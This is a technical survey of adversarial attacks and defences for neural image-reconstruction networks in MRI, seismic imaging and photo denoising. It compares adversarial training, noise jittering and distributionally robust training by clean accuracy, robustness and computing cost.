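# Adversarial training and noise training for image and signal reconstruction networks: what each defence gains and costs

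## Reconstruction from measurements and three ways to score it

Many instruments record an image only indirectly. An MRI scanner picks up signals that encode the spatial frequencies of the body inside it, and a seismic survey records echoes that geophysicists use to work out the layers of rock below. Computing the image from such data is an *inverse problem*. Over the past decade, neural networks have outperformed hand-designed methods, mostly by learning from pairs of measurements and known images.

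A small change to the measurements, chosen to do harm, can greatly change the image that a reconstruction network produces. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing how they train the networks, usually by adding a disturbance or noise during training. These fixes vary in how well they work, and several of them make reconstructions from unaltered measurements worse.

### The measurement model

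Most of this research starts from one equation:

$$y = Ax + z$$

The true image $x$ is a list of $n$ pixel values, and $y$ is the list of $m$ numbers that the instrument records. The matrix $A$, called the forward operator, describes the physics that turns the image into measurements, and $z$ is random noise. The engineer knows $A$ and $y$ and has to estimate $x$.

In denoising, $A$ is the identity, so the instrument records the image plus noise. In deconvolution, $A$ is a blur. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) uses photographs blurred with a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of two pixels. In seismic deconvolution, the source wave blurs a sparse series of reflections from the boundaries between rock layers, and the task is to sharpen them.

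Accelerated MRI is different because data are missing. A scanner samples *k-space*, the Fourier transform of the image, line by line, and an inverse Fourier transform of the full set of lines gives the image. Skipping lines shortens the scan, but infinitely many images then fit the measurements. Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018), in *fastMRI*, released the public collection of raw scans that much of this research relies on, together with a standard recipe for skipping lines. At fourfold acceleration on knee scans, the recipe keeps the 8% of lines with the lowest frequencies and adds others at random until it has about a quarter of the total.

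### Strong and weak directions

How hard an inverse problem is depends on the singular values of $A$. The singular value decomposition matches patterns $u_i$ in the image with patterns $v_i$ in the measurements, each pair with its own scaling factor $\sigma_i$:

$$Ax = \sum_i \sigma_i \langle x, u_i\rangle\, v_i$$

Suppose there are only two patterns, with $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.01$. For a blur, $u_1$ might be a broad gradient from light to dark, which the blur barely changes, and $u_2$ a set of fine stripes, which it nearly averages away. An image that contains one unit of each produces measurements of 1 and 0.01, and we add noise of 0.02 to both. Inverting $A$ divides each measurement by its $\sigma_i$, so the error is 0.02 in the gradient and 2 in the stripes, which is twice the size of the stripes.

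The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, here 100. A problem with a large condition number is *ill-conditioned*, which can happen even when no data are missing. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026) points out that a forward operator can have full rank and still have no stable inverse.

The classical remedy is regularisation. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version, which replaces the factor $1/\sigma_i$ with a bounded one, commonly $\sigma_i/(\sigma_i^2+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradient in the example keeps 99% of its strength. The noise in the stripes drops from 2 to about 0.02, but nearly all of the detail is lost too, because the stripes come back at 1% of their true strength.

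Single-coil MRI is a partial exception. With the usual scaling of the Fourier transform, its singular values are all either 1 or 0, because the scanner records a frequency properly or not at all. Weak directions can still arise from the images themselves. Two plausible knee images may differ mainly in frequencies that the scanner skipped and only slightly in those it recorded, so a network that tells them apart turns a small difference in $y$ into a large one in the output. Krainovic and colleagues account for this in their theory by using the singular values of $A$ restricted to the subspace that contains the signals. In their experiments, which agree with the general idea, networks with standard training were fairly robust in denoising and more sensitive in deconvolution and MRI.

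### Two kinds of network

A *U-net* is a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. It maps measurements to an image in one pass. For MRI, the software first puts zeros where k-space data are missing and applies the inverse Fourier transform, and the U-net then cleans up the artefacts in the resulting image. The U-net itself does not use $A$ or compare its output with the measurements. Krainovic and colleagues used U-nets throughout, with 120,000 parameters for photographs and 480,000 for MRI.

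An *unrolled network* grows out of an older approach, which looks for the image that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|^2 + r(x)$$

The first term measures disagreement with the data and $r$ penalises implausible images. Gradient descent solves this in many small steps. An unrolled network keeps the steps, fixes their number, and replaces the gradient of $r$ by a small neural network $f$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\left(A^\top(Ax_k-y) + f(x_k)\right)$$

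At each step, $Ax_k - y$ is the difference between the measurements the current image would produce and the actual ones. Multiplying by $A^\top$ converts that difference into a correction to the image, $f$ supplies a second correction learned from the training data, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Training adjusts $f$ so that the image after the last step is close to the true one. The correction through $A^\top$ is zero along any direction that $A$ does not record, so the image's component along that direction depends on $f$ and the starting image.

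*SGD Jittering* (Guan and Davenport, 2024) used ten such steps, with an $f$ of five convolutional layers for seismic data and eight for MRI. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), a review, placed unrolled networks among the best performers for MRI. Architecture complicates any comparison of defences, because much of the evidence on input noise comes from U-nets, while the evidence on noise inside the iterations comes from unrolled networks.

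### Squared error, PSNR and SSIM

The basic measure of quality is the mean squared error between the reconstruction $\hat x$ and the true image, $\mathrm{MSE} = \|\hat x - x\|^2/n$. Most papers report it on a logarithmic scale, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\max(x)^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Higher scores are better. A loss of 1 dB multiplies the squared error by $10^{0.1}$, an increase of about 26%. A gain of 1 dB cuts the squared error by about 21%, and a change of 3 dB roughly doubles or halves it.

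PSNR figures from different papers are rarely comparable. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on metrics for medical images, notes that PSNR depends strongly on how the software normalises intensities. *Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports about 32.4 dB on single-coil knee scans at fourfold acceleration, while Guan and Davenport's networks score around 28 dB on a task with the same description. Differences within one paper are much safer to interpret.

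The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. Zbontar and colleagues use windows of 7 × 7 pixels and compute

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_{\hat x}\mu_x + c_1)(2\sigma_{\hat x x} + c_2)}{(\mu_{\hat x}^2+\mu_x^2+c_1)(\sigma_{\hat x}^2+\sigma_x^2+c_2)}$$

where the $\mu$ are average intensities in the window, $\sigma_{\hat x}^2$ and $\sigma_x^2$ are variances, $\sigma_{\hat x x}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1.

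PSNR and SSIM can disagree when a reconstruction is smoothed. Zbontar and colleagues ran a classical method on fat-suppressed knee scans at eightfold acceleration and raised its smoothing weight from 0.0001 to 0.1. PSNR rose slightly, from 26.4 to 26.5 dB, while SSIM fell from 0.417 to 0.357. SSIM also cannot replace a radiologist's assessment. In the cardiac MRI challenge that *Towards Modality- and Sampling-Universal Learning Strategies for Accelerating Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) summarises, SSIM fell as radiologists rated reconstructions above the reference image.

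Small details are a bigger problem. If a 320 × 320 image reconstructed at 30 dB also lost a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels that differed from its surroundings by a fifth of the maximum brightness, the squared error would rise by about 4% and PSNR would drop by less than 0.2 dB. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces a knee scan from which a learned reconstruction removed the evidence of a torn meniscus. False additions can escape notice too. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinical evaluation of accelerated MRI in which 95.7% of sequences matched or beat the standard scan for overall quality, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts.

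### Three scores

The complete reconstruction map $H$ takes the measurements $y$ to the image $H(y)$ that the network returns. Standard training minimises the average of $\|H(y)-x\|^2$ over the training data, and the same average on similar test data measures clean accuracy. The scores below all use reconstructions from changed measurements.

**Worst-case error** gives each measurement the most damaging disturbance $e$ within a size limit:

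$$R_\varepsilon(H) = \mathbb{E}\max_{\|e\|\le\varepsilon}\|H(y+e)-x\|^2$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula reduces to the clean error. For a deep network, finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so experimenters use gradient steps to search for an $e$ that gives a large error. Their published figures are therefore lower bounds on the worst-case error. Budgets vary between papers. Krainovic and colleagues set theirs relative to the signal, with $\varepsilon^2$ below 3% of the average energy of $Ax$ for MRI and below 30% for photographs, whereas Guan and Davenport fix $\varepsilon = 1$ for both seismic data and MRI.

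**Average-case robustness** replaces the maximum with a random disturbance:

$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(H) = \mathbb{E}\,\|H(y+e)-x\|^2, \qquad e \text{ random}$$

Random disturbances are a much milder test than targeted ones of the same length. Suppose the reconstruction is plain inversion with no other noise, and that of 10,000 measured directions, one has a singular value of 0.01 and the rest have 1. A disturbance of length $\varepsilon$ aimed at the weak direction causes a squared error of $10{,}000\,\varepsilon^2$. A random disturbance of the same length puts, on average, only one ten-thousandth of its energy in that direction, so the expected squared error is about $2\varepsilon^2$. A proof of average-case robustness therefore gives little assurance of robustness to attacks.

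**Error on unfamiliar structure** concerns a change in the object itself. Let $g$ be a tumour or a thin rock layer of a kind absent from the training data. The instrument measures it along with everything else, so the measurements become $y + Ag$ and the correct image becomes $x + g$:

$$G(H) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x+g-H(y+Ag)\|^2$$

Guan and Davenport introduced this score as *generalization risk*. Their proofs take $g$ to be small Gaussian noise, while their experiments use an extra horizontal layer in a seismic profile or a giant cell tumour in a knee. A tumour looks nothing like Gaussian noise, so the proofs and experiments support each other only loosely. The score also has a floor that no training method can remove. If $Ag = 0$, the new structure does not change the measurements, so a network could reconstruct it only by luck.

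A network does well on average-case robustness if it ignores the disturbance and returns the old image $x$, but it has low error on unfamiliar structure if it reproduces the change and returns $x+g$. In Guan and Davenport's general definition of average-case robustness, the disturbance is also $Ag$, so the network receives the same input under both scores and only the correct answer differs.

This report compares training methods by which scores they improve, how much clean accuracy they lose, and how much computing time they need. Adversarial training searches for a near-worst disturbance of each training measurement and trains the network to return the clean image despite it. Input jittering instead adds fresh Gaussian noise to the measurements, again with the clean image as the target. Gradient-noise injection, which Guan and Davenport call SGD jittering, leaves the measurements unchanged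 and adds fresh noise to every image update inside an unrolled network, during training only.

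## How attacks are computed and how much damage they do

Experimenters usually estimate the worst-case error by projected gradient ascent. Like network training, this method uses gradients, but it changes the measurements and keeps the weights fixed.

### Projected gradient ascent

The attacker knows the network $H$, the measurements $y$ and the true image $x$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with no disturbance, $e_0 = 0$.
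2. Reconstruct an image from $y+e_k$ and compute the gradient $g_k$ of the squared error $\|H(y+e_k)-x\|^2$ with respect to $e_k$.
3. Move a fixed distance $\alpha$ along the gradient. Dividing $g_k$ by its own length keeps the distance the same whether the slope is steep or shallow.
4. If the disturbance is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to length $\varepsilon$. This is the projection. Return to step 2.

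In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\tilde e = e_k + \alpha\,\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|}, \qquad e_{k+1} = \tilde e\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\tilde e\|}\right)$$

The chain rule gives $g_k = 2J^\top(H(y+e_k)-x)$, where the Jacobian $J$ contains the sensitivity of each output pixel to each measurement. The attack therefore mostly changes the measurements to which the output is most sensitive. In the earlier two-pattern example, plain inversion multiplies the stripes measurement by 100, and noise causes errors of 0.02 in the broad pattern and 2 in the stripes. The two entries of $g_0$ are then 0.04 and 400, so the first step changes almost only the stripes measurement. With a budget of 0.05, the attack raises the error in the stripes from 2 to 7.

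Plain inversion is linear, so $J$ is the same everywhere and the first step already points in nearly the best direction. In a deep network, $J$ changes as the disturbance grows, and the search can get stuck at a disturbance that is only locally the worst. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) therefore repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the most damaging result. Some attacks can't start at zero. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) maximises the change from the network's own clean reconstruction $H(y)$. That change is at its minimum when $e=0$, so the gradient there is zero and the search has to start from a random disturbance.

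An attack that stops too early makes the network look more robust than it is. Ten steps of length $\varepsilon/20$, for instance, use at most half the budget. A weak attack can still prove that a network is fragile, because any large error it causes is real, but it can't prove robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues, 2022) showed serious damage with ten steps. Genzel and colleagues, who argue that networks hold up well, needed stronger evidence and ran 250 steps from each of several random starts on knee scans. They also confirmed that their attack could break a fragile network trained only on noise-free data.

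Even so, they have no proof that they came close to the maximum. Darestani and colleagues point out that a search may come close for one method and fall short for another, so small differences under attack don't show which method is more robust.

### Where the disturbance goes and how large it may be

An attack should disturb the measurements because instrument errors arise there, for example from thermal noise or a failing receiver coil. If the image itself changes, the network should reproduce the change. Limiting the size of the disturbance in the image also rules out some of the most harmful disturbances. In the two-pattern example, a disturbance of 0.05 in the stripes measurement is equivalent to adding stripes of strength 5, so an image limit of 0.05 would exclude it. Attacks on the zero-filled image that a U-net takes as input are also unrealistic because they can alter frequencies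 that the scanner never recorded.

Many MRI studies limit the Euclidean norm of $e$ to a percentage of the norm of the measurements. Others limit the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single entry. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023), for example, shows an unrolled network failing at a maximum-norm limit of 0.02. A maximum-norm limit of $\varepsilon$ lets every entry change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once, so with the 17,178 measurements in Genzel and colleagues' knee experiments, the Euclidean norm of $e$ can be as large as $131\,\varepsilon$.

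The numerical value of an attack budget also depends on how the software scales the data. Buğday and colleagues allow a change of only one millionth per entry, but their disturbances changed the zero-filled images by about 1 to 2%, which is close to the budgets of several studies that use Euclidean limits.

### Are networks less stable than classical methods?

Researchers already knew that tiny perturbations could fool image classifiers. They had less reason to expect the same failure in MRI reconstruction, because stable and accurate methods exist for it, whereas a classifier's output has to jump from one label to another somewhere. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT) and found that nearly invisible perturbations caused severe artefacts in four of them. As the perturbation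 grew, the output of one MRI network went from a high-quality image to an almost unrecognisable one. The artefact persisted when they added a smaller random perturbation, so the harmful perturbations are not isolated points.

Antun and colleagues also applied compressed sensing methods, which look for an image with few non-zero coefficients in some representation, to the perturbed data. These methods showed no visible harm, and the researchers concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable methods. But the perturbations were designed to damage the networks. The comparison shows that a disturbance aimed at one method can leave another unharmed, but not what an attack designed for compressed sensing would do.

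Genzel and colleagues ran that attack. Their classical baseline was total-variation minimisation, which picks the image with the least total change between neighbouring pixels among those that fit the data. It comes with proofs of robustness under suitable conditions. They tested more than 25 networks on several problems, including knee scans from fastMRI with about 17% of k-space sampled along radial lines. Average PSNR over 30 of these images, with disturbances of 2.5% of the measurement norm, was:

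| Method | No disturbance | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 31.70 dB | 31.42 dB | 27.85 dB |
| U-net | 31.90 dB | 31.80 dB | 30.26 dB |
| Unrolled network | 33.18 dB | 33.01 dB | 30.84 dB |

The attack lowered the score of total variation by 3.9 dB and that of the unrolled network by 2.3 dB, while random noise of the same size lowered every method's score by less than 0.3 dB. The networks faced at least as many attack steps as total variation in every experiment, so uneven attack effort doesn't explain the result. On simulated images of ellipses, which suit total variation, the networks and total variation scored about the same under attack. However, these networks had some defence because their training data included added noise.

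Darestani and colleagues attacked four methods separately on ten knee scans, with budgets of up to 8%. The methods were a U-net, an unrolled network called the end-to-end VarNet, a classical method based on wavelet sparsity, and a network that fits each scan without any training data. All four were vulnerable. Disturbances designed for the wavelet method badly damaged its own reconstructions but only mildly affected the U-net's, the reverse of what Antun and colleagues had seen.

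*On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adverserial Perturbations* (2021) reports that CG-SENSE and GRAPPA, two standard clinical methods for combining data from several receiver coils, also fail under invisible disturbances. Its attacks on unrolled networks mostly exploited the steps that use the forward operator, which suggests that ill-conditioning in the physics is a large part of the problem.

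Darestani and colleagues also tested how methods perform when moved from one knee dataset to another, between knees and brains, and to a set of unusually difficult images. Trained and untrained methods lost similar amounts of SSIM, and the method that did best on familiar data usually also did best on the new data. On 22 knee images with annotated pathologies, the methods with the best overall quality also recovered the small features best, with the VarNet first and the wavelet method last. Those features came from the dataset that supplied the training scans, so the test is weak evidence of how well the methods recover kinds of structure absent from training.

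Antun and colleagues tested whether networks could reconstruct new structures by adding card symbols and letters to images. A CT network trained only on ellipses lost all of them. The MRI network that had failed badly under tiny perturbations reproduced them well, although its training data contained nothing similar. A network that is sensitive to attack can therefore still reconstruct new structures.

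### Attacks on a diagnosis

Genzel and colleagues observed that the central part of the knee, which matters most to doctors, stayed largely intact under attack. However, their attack maximised the error over the entire image and did not target the centre. Morshuis and colleagues maximised only the error inside regions that radiologists had marked as abnormal, and these regions deteriorated far more than under a whole-image attack of the same size.

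The experiments used a U-net and a reduced VarNet, with disturbances of up to 2.5% in each coil. In one scan showing a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, a 2% disturbance made the U-net's image look like an acute injury and the VarNet's image look like an old tear, according to a senior radiologist who worked with the researchers. The VarNet, which is an unrolled network, gave better images overall but was no less sensitive to disturbances.

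Morshuis and colleagues also rotated the patient's position by up to 5 degrees, in steps of 0.1 degrees. They rotated each reconstruction back before scoring it, so a stable method's score should have dropped only slightly. Rotation did less damage than tailored noise, but it still blurred a ligament enough to risk a misdiagnosis. A range of angles lowered the score noticeably, which makes this result more relevant to clinics than a disturbance that only an optimiser would find.

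Buğday and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to add a short white line to the centre of the image. Their objective rewards a match with the line inside a small mask and penalises any change outside it. They ran the attack for 150 steps against a standard U-net and VarNet. Agreement between brain reconstructions from before and after the attack averaged only 26.0 dB for the U-net, against 41.7 dB for the VarNet, with wide variation between scans. Despite the penalty, damage often spread well beyond the line, changing the shape of knee joints and adding what looked like extra folds to brains.

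They tried to detect the false images by comparing each network's output with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data. PSNR and SSIM had almost the same spread for attacked and clean scans, so neither could identify the false images. The paper also concludes that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. That goes further than its evidence, because an optimiser produced these disturbances, and Genzel and colleagues found that random noise of similar size had very little effect.

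Classical methods can also suffer local damage. In *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022) judged reconstructions by the largest error at any one point and produced severe local artefacts in total-variation images. The same attack was less effective against networks.

### What explains the disagreement

The studies asked different questions, as their designs show:

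| Study | Goal of the attack | Size limit | Attacked a classical method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | Large change anywhere | Penalty on size, no fixed limit | No |
| Genzel and colleagues | Large error anywhere | 2.5% of Euclidean norm (knees) | Yes |
| Darestani and colleagues | Large change anywhere | 8% of Euclidean norm | Yes |
| Morshuis and colleagues | Large error in a diagnosed region | 2.5% of Euclidean norm per coil | No |
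| Buğday and colleagues | A false line in the centre | One millionth per entry | No |

Most of the dispute over whether networks are less stable than classical methods comes from the choice of baseline. Classical methods also failed each time researchers attacked them directly. Outside MRI, *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) reports that learned algorithms withstood attacks better than classical ones, although many of those attacks needed about as much power as the sensing signal. Heckel and colleagues found no conclusive evidence in 2024 that networks are more sensitive than classical methods, and Buğday and colleagues still describe the question as unsettled.

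Whether networks are stable enough to trust depends on the goal of the attack, because disturbances of the same size can cause a loss of 2 dB over a whole image or a false ligament tear. The sampling pattern also matters. When Genzel and colleagues replaced their radial lines with the parallel lines of the fastMRI recipe, total variation and a network both produced line-shaped artefacts, even though the scanner recorded more data. Darestani, Morshuis and their colleagues all used parallel lines.

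### How much a defence could gain

The attacker can always choose $e = 0$, so a network's worst-case error is never below its clean error. A defence can therefore recover at most the gap between the undefended network's error under attack and the best achievable clean error. If 33.18 dB is the best clean score that the unrolled network in the first table can reach, no defence can gain more than 2.3 dB against that attack. Defences have less to gain in denoising, where Krainovic and colleagues found standard networks fairly robust, than in deconvolution and MRI.

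No network can close the gap completely. Suppose two plausible images have noise-free measurements $2\varepsilon$ apart. The attacker can shift each set of measurements by $\varepsilon$ to the midpoint, so the network receives the same input for both images. Its output is then wrong by at least half the distance between the images for at least one of them.

In the two-pattern example, an attack with a budget of 0.05 can make stripes of strength 0 and strength 10 indistinguishable, so any reconstruction must have an error of at least 5 on one of them. Without other noise, plain inversion has a worst-case error of exactly 5, and no defence can reduce it. A defence can do better only if the real images are more limited. For example, if stripes never exceed strength 1, a network can keep the error at 1 or less by ignoring the stripes measurement, but then it removes every real stripe.

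## Adversarial training and its variants

Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and had begun applying it to reconstruction by 2020.

### The loss and one training step

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case error over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\max_{\|e\|\le\varepsilon}\|H_\theta(y+e)-x\|^2$$

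For each batch of training pairs, the software does the following:

1. It runs $K$ steps of projected gradient ascent against the current network, which gives a disturbance $e$ for each $y$.
2. It adds each $e$ to its $y$ and reconstructs an image from the sum.
3. It computes the squared error against the clean image $x$ and changes the weights slightly to reduce it, treating $e$ as a constant.

The next batch needs a new attack, because a disturbance that damaged the old network may not damage the updated one.

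A standard training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so an adversarial update with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+1$ times as much computation, or eleven times with ten steps. The attack steps must run one after another because each starts from the disturbance that the previous one produced. In an unrolled network with ten iterations, each of the eleven forward passes applies $A$ and its transpose ten times. A shorter attack takes less computation, but a network trained against weak disturbances may still fail against a longer attack.

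The two-pattern example, in which stripes of strength 1 give a measurement of 0.01, shows where clean accuracy can go. Suppose every image has stripes of strength 1 or −1, there is no other noise, and the reconstruction multiplies the stripes measurement by a gain $q$ between 0 and 100. The clean error in the stripes is then $1-0.01q$. An attack adds up to $\varepsilon q$, which makes the worst error

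$$1+(\varepsilon-0.01)\,q$$

With a budget of 0.05, this grows with $q$, so the best gain is 0 and adversarial training erases the stripes. With a budget of 0.005, it shrinks as $q$ grows, so the best gain is 100, the same as plain inversion, and adversarial training neither reduces clean accuracy nor adds robustness. Real images contain details of many strengths, so the change between the two cases is more gradual.

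The clean loss can also vanish as the data improve. In *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025) proved that adversarial training is a convergent regularisation method for linear reconstructions that apply one gain to each singular direction. This means that the reconstruction approaches the exact inverse as the noise shrinks to zero, provided that the regularisation strength also shrinks at a suitable rate.

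### A second network that produces the disturbances

To avoid a long attack on every batch, Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, trained a second network $D_\phi$ that takes the measurements and outputs a disturbance in a single pass. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\|H_\theta(y)-x\|^2+\lambda\,\|H_\theta(y+D_\phi(y))-x\|^2\right]$$

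The first term rewards clean accuracy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attacked images. A further penalty discourages disturbances whose squared length exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$, so a nominal budget of 2 corresponds to a length of about 1.4.

The second term stays off during the first epochs, because attacks on a nearly random network are nearly random too and make training diverge. After that, training splits each batch of 128 images into four parts. The disturbance network updates on one part at a time, which tunes it to a few images, and the reconstruction network then updates on the whole batch. This replaces the $K$ attack steps with a small, fixed number of extra passes, but the disturbances are not guaranteed to be close to the worst ones.

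Raj and colleagues also solved a simple linear case exactly. They assumed images with uncorrelated entries of unit variance and a single disturbance shared by all images. The strong directions then keep their exact inverse. If there is one weak direction, with singular value $\sigma$, its gain becomes

$$q=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma^2+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\varepsilon^2$$

This is the bounded factor from classical regularisation. With $\lambda = 1$ and a budget of 0.05, the gain for the stripes falls from 100 to 7.4, so they appear in the reconstruction at 7% of their true strength. Attacking each image separately would push the gain to 0, even with the clean term in the loss, because the attacker can always choose the sign that opposes that image's stripes. A disturbance shared across images can't oppose the stripes in every image, so the theorem understates how much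 clean accuracy ordinary adversarial training may lose. It does explain why accuracy should fall only slightly for a well-conditioned $A$, where $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $\alpha$ in every direction.

The experiments reconstructed handwritten digits of 784 pixels (MNIST) from 100 measurements and face photographs with 12,288 values (CelebA) from 1,000. The reconstruction networks were small, with seven and ten convolutional layers, and the nominal training budgets were 2 and 3. The comparison networks had standard training, a penalty on large weights, or a constraint that keeps every layer from amplifying its input. The experiments then tested all the networks with gradient attacks of several sizes.

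Raj and colleagues plot reconstruction error against attack size. When $A$ was a random Gaussian matrix with a condition number of about 2, the adversarially trained networks had the lowest error at every attack size, including zero. Their lead stayed roughly constant as the attack grew, so most of the improvement came from better clean reconstruction. When $A$ consisted of parts of a cosine transform, with a condition number of 8 to 9, clean errors were nearly equal and the lead grew with the attack, which is much better evidence that the defence works.

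Clean accuracy improved with the Gaussian matrix, so robustness does not always come at the expense of accuracy. But the comparison networks were trained on noise-free measurements, and none were trained with random noise. The disturbances may have helped just as any variation in the training data would, in which case searching for harmful ones was unnecessary.

### Mixing clean and attacked images

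Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, kept the gradient attack and changed the loss. Their task was denoising photographs. *Hybrid adversarial training* minimises the average of

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\|H(y)-x\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\|H(y)-H(y+e)\|^2$$

The second term compares the two reconstructions with each other instead of with the true image, so it rewards stability whether or not the output is correct. When its weight $\alpha$ is 0, the loss reduces to the standard training loss. A very large $\alpha$ favours a network that returns the same image for every input.

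The network was DnCNN, a denoiser with 20 convolutional layers, trained on Gaussian noise of up to 25/255 of the brightness range. The training attack took one step and allowed a root-mean-square change of 5/255 per pixel. It kept the disturbance's average at zero because a uniform change in brightness leaves no visible artefact. The test attack took five steps.

In the tests with attacks, the disturbance replaced part of the random noise. At a total noise level of 15/255, for example, the attacked images contained random noise of 10/255 and a disturbance of 5/255. Average PSNR at this level, with $\alpha=1$, was:

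| Training | Greyscale, no attack | Greyscale, attack | Colour, no attack | Colour, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.68 dB | 26.66 dB | 33.98 dB | 29.31 dB |
| Attacked images only | 31.53 dB | 27.43 dB | 33.45 dB | 29.79 dB |
| Hybrid | 31.36 dB | 28.34 dB | 33.67 dB | 30.03 dB |

The attack lowered the standard network's score by 5 dB on greyscale images. A photograph with this much noise scores about 24.6 dB before any denoising, so under attack the network improved on its input by only about 2 dB. Krainovic and colleagues found that denoisers are fairly robust, which would suggest a milder failure than this.

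Hybrid training recovered about a third of the loss on greyscale images. Across four test sets and two noise levels, it gained 0.6 to 2.1 dB under this attack and lost 0.27 to 0.41 dB of clean accuracy, which means 6 to 10% more squared error. The attack used only five steps, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Training on attacked images alone was less robust than hybrid training on both greyscale and colour images. It lost less clean accuracy than hybrid training on greyscale images but more on colour ones.

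Yan and colleagues also tested whether robustness helps networks trained only on synthetic Gaussian noise to remove noise from real cameras, setting $\alpha=2$. On a set of smartphone photographs called SIDD, hybrid training raised PSNR from 27.20 to 33.44 dB, close to the 33.50 dB reached by a network trained on real pairs of noisy and clean photographs. The gains on two other sets were 2.0 and 2.7 dB. On one of those, PolyU, the standard network scored below the classical filter BM3D, and hybrid training beat BM3D by only 0.4 dB.

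Training on attacked images alone did not improve results on the SIDD photographs, where the score was 27.08 dB. The benefit on SIDD seems to come more from the hybrid loss, which encourages similar outputs for similar inputs, than from the attacked images. Results on real noise were best with $\alpha$ around 1 or 2 and started to worsen when the training budget exceeded 7/255, while accuracy on Gaussian noise fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose.

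These gains don't carry over to unfamiliar structure, because a network can score well on camera noise by removing everything it does not recognise.

### Guarding against nearby data distributions

Yan's network gained on real noise as a side effect. van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, made changes in the noise the target of training. Their framework minimises the error under the worst data distribution within a given distance of the training distribution. In the version they focus on, the true images stay fixed and only the measurements move, each from $y$ to some $v$:

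$$\min_H\ \max_{\mathbb{E}\|v-y\|^2\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|H(v)-x\|^2$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ here limits the average squared length of the disturbances over the whole dataset. Ordinary adversarial training might allow each of 100 scans a disturbance of length 1. The new constraint would also allow a disturbance of length 10 on the most vulnerable scan and none on the other 99.

Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the network, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in the measurements, and let $R$ be its mean squared error on the original data. Moving a measurement by some distance can move the output by at most $L$ times that distance, so the worst average squared error is at most

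$$\left(\sqrt{R}+L\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

The term with $L$ penalizes networks that amplify disturbances. Plain inversion in the two-pattern example has $L=100$ and, without noise, $R=0$. If $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the error bound is 5, and an attack on the stripes reaches it. Earlier versions of distributionally robust training also allow the images $x$ to change, which replaces $L$ by $\sqrt{1+L^2}$. This makes a clear difference when $L$ is near 1 but almost none when $L$ is 100, so the new version helps least on the most ill-conditioned problems.

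The worst distribution is too hard to compute directly, and the experiments use a smoothed version of the problem. For each image, the software draws several noisy copies $v$ of the measurements and combines their errors. With $x$ held fixed, the main part of the loss is

$$\lambda\delta\ \mathbb{E}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_v \exp\!\left(\frac{\|H(v)-x\|^2}{\lambda\delta}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the added noise and a search determines $\lambda$. This expression gives extra weight to the copies with large errors. If three copies have errors of 1, 2 and 6, their plain average is 3. The formula gives 3.2 when $\lambda\delta=10$, 4.9 when it is 1, and 5.9 when it is 0.1. The loss therefore lies between averaging over random noise and taking the maximum over the samples. Unlike attack steps, the copies don't depend on one another and can run in parallel. The search for $\lambda$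 adds its own cost, because it optimises the network again for each candidate value.

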